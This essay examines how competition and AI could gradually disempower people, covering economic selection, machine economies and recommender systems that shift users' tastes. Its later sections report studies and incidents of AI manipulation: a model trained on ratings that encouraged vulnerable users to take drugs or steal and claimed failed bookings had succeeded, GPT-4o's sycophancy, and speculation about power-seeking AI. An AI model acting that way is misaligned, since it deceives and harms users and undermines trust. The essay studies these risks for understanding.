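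Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of economic power shrinks until nearly all activity goes into computing that doesn't benefit them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or energy because AI systems can pay more for the same land and electricity. Neither outcome is the same as capture. In the first, for example, a retired teacher could spend every day painting for the love of it.

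The mechanism for culture comes closer to capturing human intentions. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. A recipe spreads because it is useful, while a conspiracy theory may spread by exploiting fear. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, which has limited the harm they could do, because a custom that ruined every community that adopted it would run out of followers. AI systems that write, select and pass on culture would loosen this limit. A custom could then survive because machines copy it easily, even if it is bad for people.

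Their early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data for later models. People could then get other companies' models to behave the same way with a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because machines could reproduce it so easily.

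Kulveit and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which AI-made culture reliably overrides people's judgement and uses their energy for goals useful to AI systems. This would meet the definition of capture if people could not recover their judgement. They say this might happen but do not estimate how likely it is.

The links that might let a healthy part of society correct an unhealthy one can also spread damage, because money influences law and culture whatever the money is for. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both. Fixing a problem in one part of society can also move it to another. If AI takes most jobs, a government might tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need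 to listen to their citizens.

That comparison is evidence of a risk rather than a rule, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. But Norway still needs its citizens' labour, and no existing country shows what happens when a state needs almost nothing from its people.

### One percentage point of growth

A small calculation makes it easier to see how far selection can go. Suppose two groups begin with equal wealth. The first grows by 3% a year. The second grows by 2%, because it spends more on music, festivals and care for the old. After *t* years, the slower group's share of total wealth is

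1 / (1 + (1.03 / 1.02)^*t*).

The first column of results shows this share. In the second, 0.1% of the faster group moves to the slower one each year, taking its wealth along. These might be people who inherit a fortune and decide to spend it on an orchestra.

| Years | Slower group's share, no defection | Slower group's share, 0.1% defect each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 27% | 33% |
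| 200 | 12% | 21% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.006% | 10% |

If no one defects, the faster group is clearly dominant after 500 years, and the festivals would barely show up in a survey of the whole economy. But the slower group's share never reaches zero, and its wealth has grown about 20,000-fold, so there could be far more music than at the start even though the group's share has fallen.

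With defection, the slower group's share stops falling near 10%, where it loses as much each year through slower growth as it gains from new arrivals. As a rule of thumb, the share settles at the defection rate divided by the gap in growth rates, here 0.1% divided by 1%. A small but steady flow of people who change their minds is therefore enough to prevent total dominance. If 1% of the faster group defected each year, the slower group would eventually hold nearly everything.

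The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the faster group grew by 12% a year, as an economy of machines might, the slower group's share would fall below 1% within 50 years without defection and settle at about 1% with it. If 1% of the slower group also left for the faster one each year, the original floor of 10% would drop to about 5%. If the faster group could stop its members from leaving, there would be no floor.

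A share can also reach zero in practice when the total cannot grow. If the percentages describe people and the land supports only 10 million of them, the formula leaves fewer than one person in the slower group after about 1,650 years without defection. The slower group could disappear much sooner if the faster group bought or seized the land where the slower group lives. Competition for a fixed resource is therefore much more dangerous to other motives than a difference in growth alone.

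The claim of total capture depends most on the assumption that each group's motives determine its growth. Selection acts on what people do. A woman who runs a company to pay for a children's hospital can expand the company as fast as a rival who loves only money, until she pays for the hospital. If her generosity also attracts loyal staff, she may expand it faster. Selection removes a motive only to the extent that acting on it slows growth, and the calculation assumes this slowdown from the start.

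### Caps and common ownership

The calculation also assumes that each group grows at a constant rate forever, which is impossible on a finite planet. Landry made this point on The Jim Rutt Show, saying that if energy use kept growing as it has for the last thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the sun's in well under 400 years. His general point is correct, but his estimate is too pessimistic. Producing that much heat would take more than a billion times as much energy as people use now. To reach that in 400 years, energy use would have to grow by over 5% a year, much faster than it has over the past two centuries.

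Rutt drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. He cited the economist Herbert Stein's remark that something that cannot go on forever will stop, and argued that people could choose where it stops. He proposed a limit of 4,000 watts of continuous energy use per person, roughly the level in Portugal, where people live well. Such a limit is the standard remedy for a multipolar trap, and it works like a law against night work for bakers.

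Landry replied that the proposal is itself a collective action problem, because the most powerful parties would have to agree to it. He is right that a country could gain by ignoring the cap while others kept to it. But power stations are hard to hide, so others would probably notice. Whether they could do anything about it would depend on the country. The objection shows that a cap is hard to achieve, but it has little bearing on whether the cap would work once in place.

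Rutt's second proposal was social ownership. If machines did all the necessary work and everyone owned them, people could spend their time singing, dancing and playing the banjo. The economist Ludwig von Mises had argued in the 1920s that central planners could not work out what to produce and how to distribute it. Rutt thought AI might now be able to do this. Citizens would decide roughly how much food and clothing they wanted, and the machines would organise production.

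Landry doubted that calculation had ever been the main problem. A planning system needs to know what people value, and people with access to it will try to manipulate it for their own advantage. The system might also appear to follow instructions while favouring its own growth. Rutt answered that people could watch it minute by minute and intervene. Landry replied that whoever can watch everything has a great deal of power.

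These are good reasons to think common ownership would not be enough, but they do not show that it must fail. Owners who do not compete with one another can give up some growth, which private owners in a competitive trap cannot do. But a country with common ownership would still compete with other countries. Alexander raised the same difficulty about authoritarian government, which might suppress competition at home and then lose to foreign rivals that had not.

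### Unpredictable programs and tame machines

Landry also uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can keep AI systems serving human purposes. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, such as ever outputting the number seven. The only exceptions are trivial properties that all programs have or all lack. Landry concludes that we cannot know whether an AI system will be even 10% aligned with human interests for even ten minutes.

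This does not follow, because the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. A proof about one particular program is still possible, and a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to predict. Designers can also restrict themselves to programs simple enough to check. The theorem also gives no percentages. Rutt compared AI to a bridge, which engineers cannot guarantee against every earthquake but can make safe enough. He added that one can send a language model a million test questions and study the answers.

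Landry's better reply was that tests show how a system behaves under the test conditions, and that those conditions change when a system's output affects its later input. A model that behaved well last year may now encounter large amounts of text written by other models. This is a serious practical difficulty, but Rice's theorem cannot settle it, because researchers have to observe how particular systems behave in particular surroundings.

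Another objection is that even if AI systems evolve, the outcome depends on who selects them. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet the three usual conditions for natural selection: they vary, some variants spread more than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. He expected the result to be selfish systems that seek power. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that domestic animals meet these conditions too. Breeders have often selected for docility, so survival of the fittest can produce tame animals if the breeder decides what counts as fit.

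Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development differs from typical biological evolution on many of them. Engineers copy ideas from rival systems, so there are no separate family lines. They also replace whole designs at once and can partly foresee a change's effects. The more that intelligent planning directs the process, the less reason there is to expect the traits that blind selection produces. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that highly intelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

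Domestication is a strong reply to Landry and Ellen as long as people still decide which systems survive. It is a weaker reply to the claim about economic motives, because breeders can have economic motives themselves. They selected the domestic broiler hen for cheap meat, for example. Companies that select AI systems for revenue may likewise get obedient machines that serve the economy very well. The pressure towards economic ends would then come from competition between the companies, as it did among the coffee plantations.

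### Whether other motives can hold their own

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up that competition in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He distinguished between the work someone does, the values that direct it and the things those values concern. Parents can hire a guard for their children without being good at guarding themselves. Similarly, people might become uncompetitive as workers while capable AI systems compete on their behalf, for the sake of things people care about.

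He then distinguished two problems that people often call "Moloch". The first is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer to spend less and would benefit from an agreement. The second, harder problem arises when a competitor's values give it an advantage. Many writers assume that this cannot happen, because a competitor with good values can copy any strategy that works and use the proceeds for its own aims. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this the strategy-stealing assumption.

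Carlsmith thinks the assumption may be false. His main example is a competitor, which he compares to locusts, that values growth and consuming resources for their own sake. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. A competitor that wanted to use the galaxy for something else would hesitate, and it could not bargain with the locusts, because endless expansion is what they want. Good values might also be a handicap in other ways, because someone who refuses to lie, takes time to reflect or has to protect fragile human bodies faces constraints that a ruthless rival avoids.

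The growth calculation also shows a drawback of strategy-stealing. The slower group could keep its share by reinvesting as much as the faster one and postponing its festivals for 500 years. It would then face the same choice, and would lose some of its share in any year it held the festivals. If it always postponed them, its members would still love music but would live exactly like people who did not, so they would have escaped psychological capture by accepting functional capture. A group that wants its motives to affect its life must eventually devote resources to them, and so must either accept some loss of share or find a way to limit the competition.

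Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require substantial limits on competitors, at least locust-like ones, and he finds this frightening. An authority strong enough to prevent locust-like values from arising or growing could become a tyranny or stop all change. He is also unsure how bleak a world of locusts would be, since they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

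Some restraint has lasted a long time without such an authority. One of Ellen's critics gave the example of India, where people could eat far more cattle, but the Hindu majority has refused to and their religion has not evolved to permit it. Another participant in the discussion suggested an economic reason for this, since a family without land can own a cow and let it graze on other people's land. Even if that explains part of the custom, a devout family that keeps feeding a cow past milking age is giving something up for a non-economic motive.

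Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in evolution, and that cows, unlike machines, need nearly the same surroundings as people. He also argued that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because the few without it could keep expanding until they had killed everyone. That may be the right standard for human survival. But total capture allows no exceptions, so a single community that keeps sparing its cows to its own disadvantage is a counterexample.

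## Would a machine economy use living things or do without them?

Landry and Ellen's forecast fits poorly with the claim of total capture. An economy that sets people's intentions must have some use for what people do. In a machine economy, machines do most of the work and most output goes to making and running machines. If machines could do everything better than people, there would be little to gain from capturing anyone's intentions, and people would more likely be displaced.

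Suppose, for example, that a company earns 200 dollars on each electric bicycle, and an advertising campaign raises the chance that a given woman buys one from 1% to 2%. On average the company gains 2 dollars, so it can afford to spend up to that much on influencing her. If she loses her job and has no money, influencing her is worth nothing to the company, however easily it could change her mind.

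Others have reasons to influence her besides her purchases. An employer wants her to work hard, a party wants her vote, and a developer wants her not to object to the data centre at the end of her road. People's consent would probably keep its value longest, because those who produce nothing can still vote against a power station or block a road. But if machines could also withstand that opposition, nobody would have an economic reason to change what people want.

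Capture would therefore happen mainly during a transition in which people still work, buy, vote and consent. The transition could last for generations, and habits formed during it could outlast their usefulness. Once it ended, though, displaced people would not even be functionally captured, because their actions would no longer help keep the system going. If a man plays chess all day in a fully automated economy, for example, his chess serves only him and his opponent, though he may be in great danger if machines can outbid him for food and land.

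### Ellen's three kinds of labour

In a discussion of *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen asks what people could offer that would make machines keep them around. His answer is labour, which he divides into three kinds, and he argues that each would lose its value.

Physical labour means moving matter, as in harvesting crops or building houses. Ellen writes that machines already do most of it and leave people to steer as "a kind of intellectual appendage", much like Marx's "conscious linkages". Computers can take over the steering too, and robots can work for days in heat that would kill a person. He concludes that human physical labour would be worth "effectively nil" in a machine world, and compares its decline to that of horses after the car arrived.

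Ellen argues that their materials make computers better suited than brains to intellectual labour, which means processing information. Computer parts are solid and standardised, so they behave consistently and pass signals as electrons or light, while a brain has to move bulky molecules. Computers can also instantly exchange information that people must type or say aloud. He grants that brains use less energy to process information, but points out that people can build power stations to supply the extra energy computers need.

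Reproductive labour includes sex, pregnancy and birth, without which there would be no workers of any kind. Machines would not need it, because factories make them part by part, at temperatures and with chemicals that are lethal to people. People would have to build the first refineries and cleanrooms, but after that they would only need to stay away.

The comparison with horses is a good one, but it only partly supports Ellen's argument. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Farmers bought tractors and bred fewer animals, and nobody had to change what horses wanted. Yet the United States still has more than six million horses. People keep most of them for riding, showing or racing, and many are alive because somebody enjoys having them. People in a machine economy would need either someone who enjoyed having them around or enough property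 to live on.

An economist might object that, by the principle of comparative advantage, people can find work even if machines are better at everything. Suppose that in one day a machine can test 1,000 chips or clear 10 drains, while a woman can test 10 chips or clear 1 drain. If she clears a drain, she frees a tenth of the machine's day, enough for it to test another 100 chips. Her day's work is therefore worth up to 100 chips, even though the machine is faster at both jobs.

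The principle shows that trade with her is worthwhile, but not that she could live on her wage. If the land and energy that sustain her for a day could instead run machines that test 150 chips, the economy would produce more without her. Ellen's argument is strong if machines compete with people for the same resources and people own none of them. It is much weaker if the woman owns the land, since she can then grow her own food whatever her labour is worth.

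### How much the economy still depends on people

For now, the US economy depends heavily on people as consumers and workers. Consumer spending was 67.6% of gross domestic product in the third quarter of 2026, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), citing the Commerce Department, reports that workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in that quarter. Gross domestic income counts the income from production rather than the spending on it. The article adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low, using a different measure.

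This is what we would expect from gradual disempowerment, but AI need not be the cause. The think tank ITIF's *The false panic over workers' declining share of income* notes that the national accounts count as income the rent homeowners would receive if they let their homes. Wages and salaries rose by 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, while rental income rose by 92%. That part of the change has more to do with a housing shortage than with machines. Workers' income can also rise while their share falls, and the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

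People can also remain important as buyers after they become less important as workers. The economist Dean Baker attributes the recent growth in consumption to stock gains (*Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, 2026). A couple who live on their shares in a chip maker still buy groceries, and a supermarket still has reason to influence which ones they choose. In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff describes how people could lose this role too, if the owners of AI companies sold mainly to AI systems that needed things to do their work. National accounts would usually record a data centre's purchase of chips as investment, so consumer spending's recorded share of such an economy would fall.

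There are some signs that what the economy builds is changing. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* that spending on AI equipment rose by 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026 while housing investment fell by 3.3%. Baker argues that the AI boom is taking workers and materials from other projects, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. This looks like a mild version of machines outbidding people for resources. Businesses in several parts of the country also cannot find enough builders, which is evidence against applying Ellen's estimate of human physical labour to the present.

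Earlier shifts away from consumer spending reversed. The historian Louis Hyman told Marketplace that businesses were the big spenders in the late nineteenth century, when they were investing in railways. In 1944, with wartime rationing and a campaign to make people save, consumer spending was less than half of GDP. Consumers became more important again after both periods, and rising wages caused much of that change in the twentieth century. If AI replaced most workers, rising wages could not restore consumer spending in this way.

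### Keeping the living parts

Ellen considers whether people might avoid displacement by merging with machines. "Human-machine cyborgs may exist over the short term," he writes, but he expects the soft parts to hinder the hard ones, so that selection removes them.

Another participant in the *Designing for perpetual control* discussion replied that hybrids are often better than uniform systems. AI systems today use graphics processors for models and ordinary processors for the surrounding software, and nobody expects a single type of chip to replace both soon. This analogy is weak because both types of processor are silicon and work well in the same cool, dry room, whereas Ellen argued that living tissue and machinery need different conditions.

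The participant also suggested that some AI systems might enjoy human or animal experiences and find it easier to get them by merging with living bodies than by imitating them in silicon. Life would then survive because something valued experience for its own sake. The claim of total capture would also be false, since the machine economy would contain a motive that was neither technological nor economic. But this requires AI systems that have experiences and prefer this kind, and nobody knows whether such systems will exist.

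Even then, the participant conceded, wanting living things around does not guarantee treating them gently. Farm animals are the obvious example.

### Animals that already serve an economy

Livestock are the closest existing example of animals whose lives serve economic aims. Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the world's domesticated mammals weigh about 630 million tonnes, people about 390 million, and wild mammals about 60 million, with about two-thirds of that in the sea. Domesticated mammals therefore make up more than nine-tenths of the weight of all non-human mammals. The same group later estimated that in 1850 wild mammals weighed about as much as people and their domesticated mammals together.

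On a typical dairy farm, a technician inseminates a cow with semen from a bull whose daughters gave plenty of milk, and a lorry moves her when the farmer sells her. She might live for 20 years, but the farmer usually sends her to slaughter after five or six, when keeping her no longer pays. Her high yield meets the test for functional capture because it persists only while it serves the dairy business. Like the broiler hen, she still has her own drives, and she calls for her calf when the farmer takes it away.

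Breeding can alter these drives as well as exploit them. A broody hen stops laying and sits on her eggs, so breeders of commercial laying hens have largely bred out broodiness, but not the urge to find a nest. Jonathan Cooper and Michael Appleby found in 2003 that hens about to lay would work at least as hard to reach a nest as they would for food after several hours without it. A century of selection for egg production has changed how often hens lay and which urges they have, but it hasn't given them economic motives.

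A plant or a bacterium makes no plans, so only functional capture can apply to it, and functional capture covers a small part of life. High-yielding wheat exists because farmers sow it, but the poppies between the rows survive despite farmers' efforts to remove them. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that crops make up about 2% of the world's plant biomass.

The economy affects much of the rest of life without using it. Warmer seas change where plankton live, for instance, but the plankton's survival does not depend on their usefulness to industry.

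### Steered insects and neurons in a dish

Electronics can control an animal's movements more directly than a farmer can. Hirotaka Sato, Michel Maharbiz and colleagues showed in 2009 that radio signals to implanted electrodes could make a beetle start flying, stop and turn. Later work has often used large cockroaches carrying small electronic backpacks. A pulse to one antenna makes the insect turn away, as if it had touched a wall on that side. After an earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, a team from Singapore used ten of these cockroaches, with cameras and sensors, to search collapsed buildings.

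The electrode works a little like a horse's rein. It turns the cockroach by producing a sensation the animal already responds to, though the response may weaken as the pulses go on. Between pulses the cockroach explores and climbs as usual, which is one reason for using an insect, since tiny robots move poorly over rubble and drain their batteries quickly. The steering thus serves an outside purpose without giving the cockroach a new motive. As far as anyone knows, the cockroach also has no capacity for reflection that the steering could bypass.

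Cultured neurons are living parts that can be used without a whole animal. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 neurons on a chip had improved at the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. *Let's not farm human brains* (epistemicfool, 2026) notes that the company now sells access to its cultures as "Wetware-as-a-service", and also mentions a dish of neurons playing Doom, a more complicated game.

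Neuron cultures give some support to the idea that a machine economy might keep living material, since neurons use little energy. But they need warmth, nutrients and protection from infection, and Cortical Labs advertises a life of up to six months for the cells in its CL1 computer, far shorter than a chip's. Even if such cultures succeeded, they would be little comfort to people, because an economy full of human neurons in dishes might contain no human beings, and so nobody to act from love or any other motive.

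### Could people and AI become one evolutionary individual?

In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued that a more complete merger was possible, in which people and AI could come to function as a single individual on which selection acts as a whole, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). An evolutionary individual is a unit that reproduces and passes on its traits. A liver cell divides, but it is not an evolutionary individual because its genes reach the next generation only through the person's children.

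Their main precedent is the complex cell. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, another kind of microbe. Its descendants became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Both partners had once reproduced on their own, but eventually neither could live without the other. The fusion made all animals and plants possible.

A person who uses an AI assistant every day is a long way from that. Rainey (2023) argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that children would first have to inherit the interactions with AI that affect survival and reproduction. He thought this would be technically easy, because a device could copy the algorithms of the parents' AI to the child's. A law or custom could then make the copying universal. Natural selection would then act on pairs of person and AI, because the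 pairs would differ, some would have more children, and the children's pairs would resemble those of their parents.

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) explains why current AI does not meet this condition. Developers retrain large language models and keep the improvements, but the models do not reproduce together with their users. The models can change which people thrive without forming a new individual with any of them. Rainey also considers AI systems that reproduce on their own and enter partnerships with people, as microbes do with their hosts. The interests of the AI systems and the people could then diverge, and the partnership would need a way to punish or exclude cheats.

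Selection on families also faces practical obstacles. Parents already pass on phones, subscriptions and settings, but a twelve-year-old can break the line of inheritance by switching to another company's assistant. Selection would need many human generations under a stable rule. Each generation lasts 25 years or more, and AI companies replace their models far more often. Governments could also refuse to make such a rule, or repeal it. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, likewise describes the outcome as dependent on governance.

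Businesses could provide a faster route. In Rainey's 2026 article, a company stores its routines, training and decision rules in an AI system, which can be copied to a new site and recruit new staff. Suppose a chain of clinics does this. The clinics that are easiest to copy become more common, and each keeps the nurses who follow the system's instructions. This would be functional capture without anyone changing how they have children. But a nurse who dislikes the routine can resign, as long as other employers exist, and she still has a family life outside work.

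Rainey warns that people might not control a true composite, even though they created AI. In the partnership between an archaeon and a bacterium, the archaeon's side gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. People could likewise end up in the mitochondrion's "essential but subordinate role".

Mitochondria are also the best precedent for the view that hybrids can last, but they have lasted because the cell needs the energy they supply. Both original partners were living cells and shared much of their chemistry. In Rainey's account, the subordinate humans would still be essential, which Ellen denies. If Ellen is right about labour, the composite would not need to keep its human half.

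A shared evolutionary fate would not necessarily produce a shared mind either. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation a human–AI composite would need to count as one cognitive individual. Without that organisation, a woman could depend on her inherited AI for her livelihood and her chances of having children and still object to the arrangement.

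## Why might AI systems come to change what people want?

Competition between groups can remove a motive by replacing the people who hold it, which usually takes generations. AI systems might change what people want within a single lifetime. A system rewarded for holding someone's attention can sometimes earn more reward by changing that person's tastes than by satisfying them. This could happen without any company intending it or any system wanting to control people.

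### Ten bad days, then ninety good ones

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a program gives it a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. For a video feed, the reward might be the minutes a user watches. For a chatbot, it might be a thumbs-up. Over *n* days, the training tries to maximise the sum

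*r*(*a*₁, *θ*₁) + *r*(*a*₂, *θ*₂) + … + *r*(*a*ₙ, *θ*ₙ),

where each *a* is what the system shows that day, each *θ* is the user's tastes that day, and *r* is the resulting reward. Tomorrow's tastes depend partly on what the system shows today. The system can therefore raise the total by choosing content that suits the user's tastes, or by moving those tastes to where rewards are higher. The formula treats both as equally good.

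Suppose a feed can show a woman either varied content or compulsive content. Varied content earns 0.5 a day. Compulsive content earns only 0.2 a day at first, because she finds it tiresome, but after ten days her tastes have shifted and it earns 0.9 a day. Over 100 days, varied content earns 50, while compulsive content earns 2 in the first ten days and 81 in the next ninety, or 83 in total. The totals are equal at 17.5 days, and over any longer period the feed earns more by changing her tastes.

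The compulsive strategy of shifting users' tastes would still earn the system more over 100 days than the alternative, as long as fewer than about 40% of users left on the first day and earned it nothing.

A system rewarded only for the current day would not start showing her compulsive content, because the reward would be 0.2 instead of 0.5. But if her tastes had already shifted for some other reason, the same system would show her compulsive content every day, because the reward would now be 0.9. A short horizon therefore removes the system's incentive to change her tastes, but it doesn't reverse a change that has already happened.

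### Incentives that a change in training can expose

Rewarding a system only for its present performance is also harder than it sounds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they will receive later. For example, a news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can score higher by learning to predict better or by making its readers more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change the data hidden if the system does not act on it.

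In one of their tests, a program repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its score in the current round should not cooperate, and with ordinary training almost none did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs then cooperated, although the reward had not changed. Copies that had been cooperating were gaining points from their earlier moves when the copies were compared, so they tended to survive.

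The researchers also simulated a simple news recommender whose readers grow more interested in any topic they see at the top of the page and visit less if the top story bores them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of readers change faster. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60% showed this extra drift. Some of the drift came from readers leaving rather than from changes in individual readers' interests.

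Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the programs through different copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefited the next program to use that copy. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

A company adds a similar layer of selection when it tests several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best figures. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The training worked on one reply at a time, and most of the reward came from annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging. Meta then gave each new version to a random group of users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters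 and up to 19.4% in how much they used them.

These gains do not show that anyone's tastes changed, since more entertaining characters would produce the same figures. In addition, the compulsive strategy in the example above would lose a one-week test, earning 1.4 against 3.5 for varied content. But if the woman's tastes took two days to shift instead of ten, it would earn 4.9 and win.

### What a longer horizon does to simulated users

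In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared short and long horizons by simulating users whose tastes could move along a scale. Users chose more predictably near two points on this scale, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. All the users started some distance from both points.

The researchers trained one recommender for immediate engagement and another for long-term engagement. They then scored the items that users chose by three standards: the users' tastes at the time, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. They trained a third recommender to do well by all three.

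| Training | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, all three standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but it recommended items its users would have found worthless by their initial tastes. Adding the other two standards largely corrected this, and worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from records of past choices, which is all a real company would have.

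Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30%, and a company that accepted it when its rivals did not would face the coffee growers' problem. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. Their results show that the incentive can operate as the theory predicts, but not how strong it is in any real feed.

### Whose preferences should count?

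That remedy uses people's earlier or undisturbed tastes as a safe standard. Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argued that every simple choice of standard fails in some cases. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100, but it converts him, and each later one scores +100.

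If the system counts Bob's current tastes at each step, converting him yields a higher total reward from the third item onwards. The paper proves a more general result for systems that can permanently change someone's preferences. If the best average reward after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, then every optimal strategy over a long enough horizon includes the change. The video feed meets this condition because the best average reward is 0.9 after the change and 0.5 without it.

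Judging the system by Bob's final tastes is worse, because once his tastes have changed, he approves of everything he saw, including the item that changed them. The system is therefore rewarded for manipulating him even if it acts only once.

A system that follows his initial tastes protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him a believer and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Such a system can also make someone miserable. Another character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to loathe it.

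A short horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust in the site later, so only a system optimized for short-term results would favor it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait.

The paper compares eight objectives. The most cautious one permits only strategies that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no system. This rules out all the manipulation described above, but in Bob's case it also prevents the system from doing anything.

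The mathematics also cannot distinguish manipulation from education. A girl who finds scales dull in her first month of piano lessons but later loves playing has the same pattern of rewards as the woman with the feed. Telling them apart requires asking how the change happened and whether the person could still reverse it, two of the questions that separate influence from capture. The paper concludes that designers must either build systems that do very little or make risky judgements about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, because people generally manage to help others whose wishes are changing, even without a complete theory of how to do it.

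### Training on approval

Chatbots can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as well as from time spent. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training on such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained a small language model that already had safety training, using ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, if those users rewarded it for doing so. A version that booked flights learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users could not see the error.

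The researchers then ran simulated conversations about personal problems in which only 2% of users were gullible and rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the gullible users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful answers almost only to them. This behaviour is hard to detect because it has little effect on an average over all users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored about the same as before this training.

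Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying but led it to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

These experiments used simulated users, and the conversations lasted only one or two steps. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The models mostly exploited weaknesses the users already had, so the experiments are better evidence for targeted manipulation than for a slow change of tastes.

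A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal, as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported. According to deeplearning.ai's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because it did well in trials with users.

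*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback, and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users later regret. But Bob was satisfied in the long term too, so training for long-term satisfaction could reward any influence that users come to approve of.

### How much flattery pays?

OpenAI's update was an extreme case of a common tendency. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When given posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. In two experiments, 1,604 participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than those that did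 not flatter them, and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

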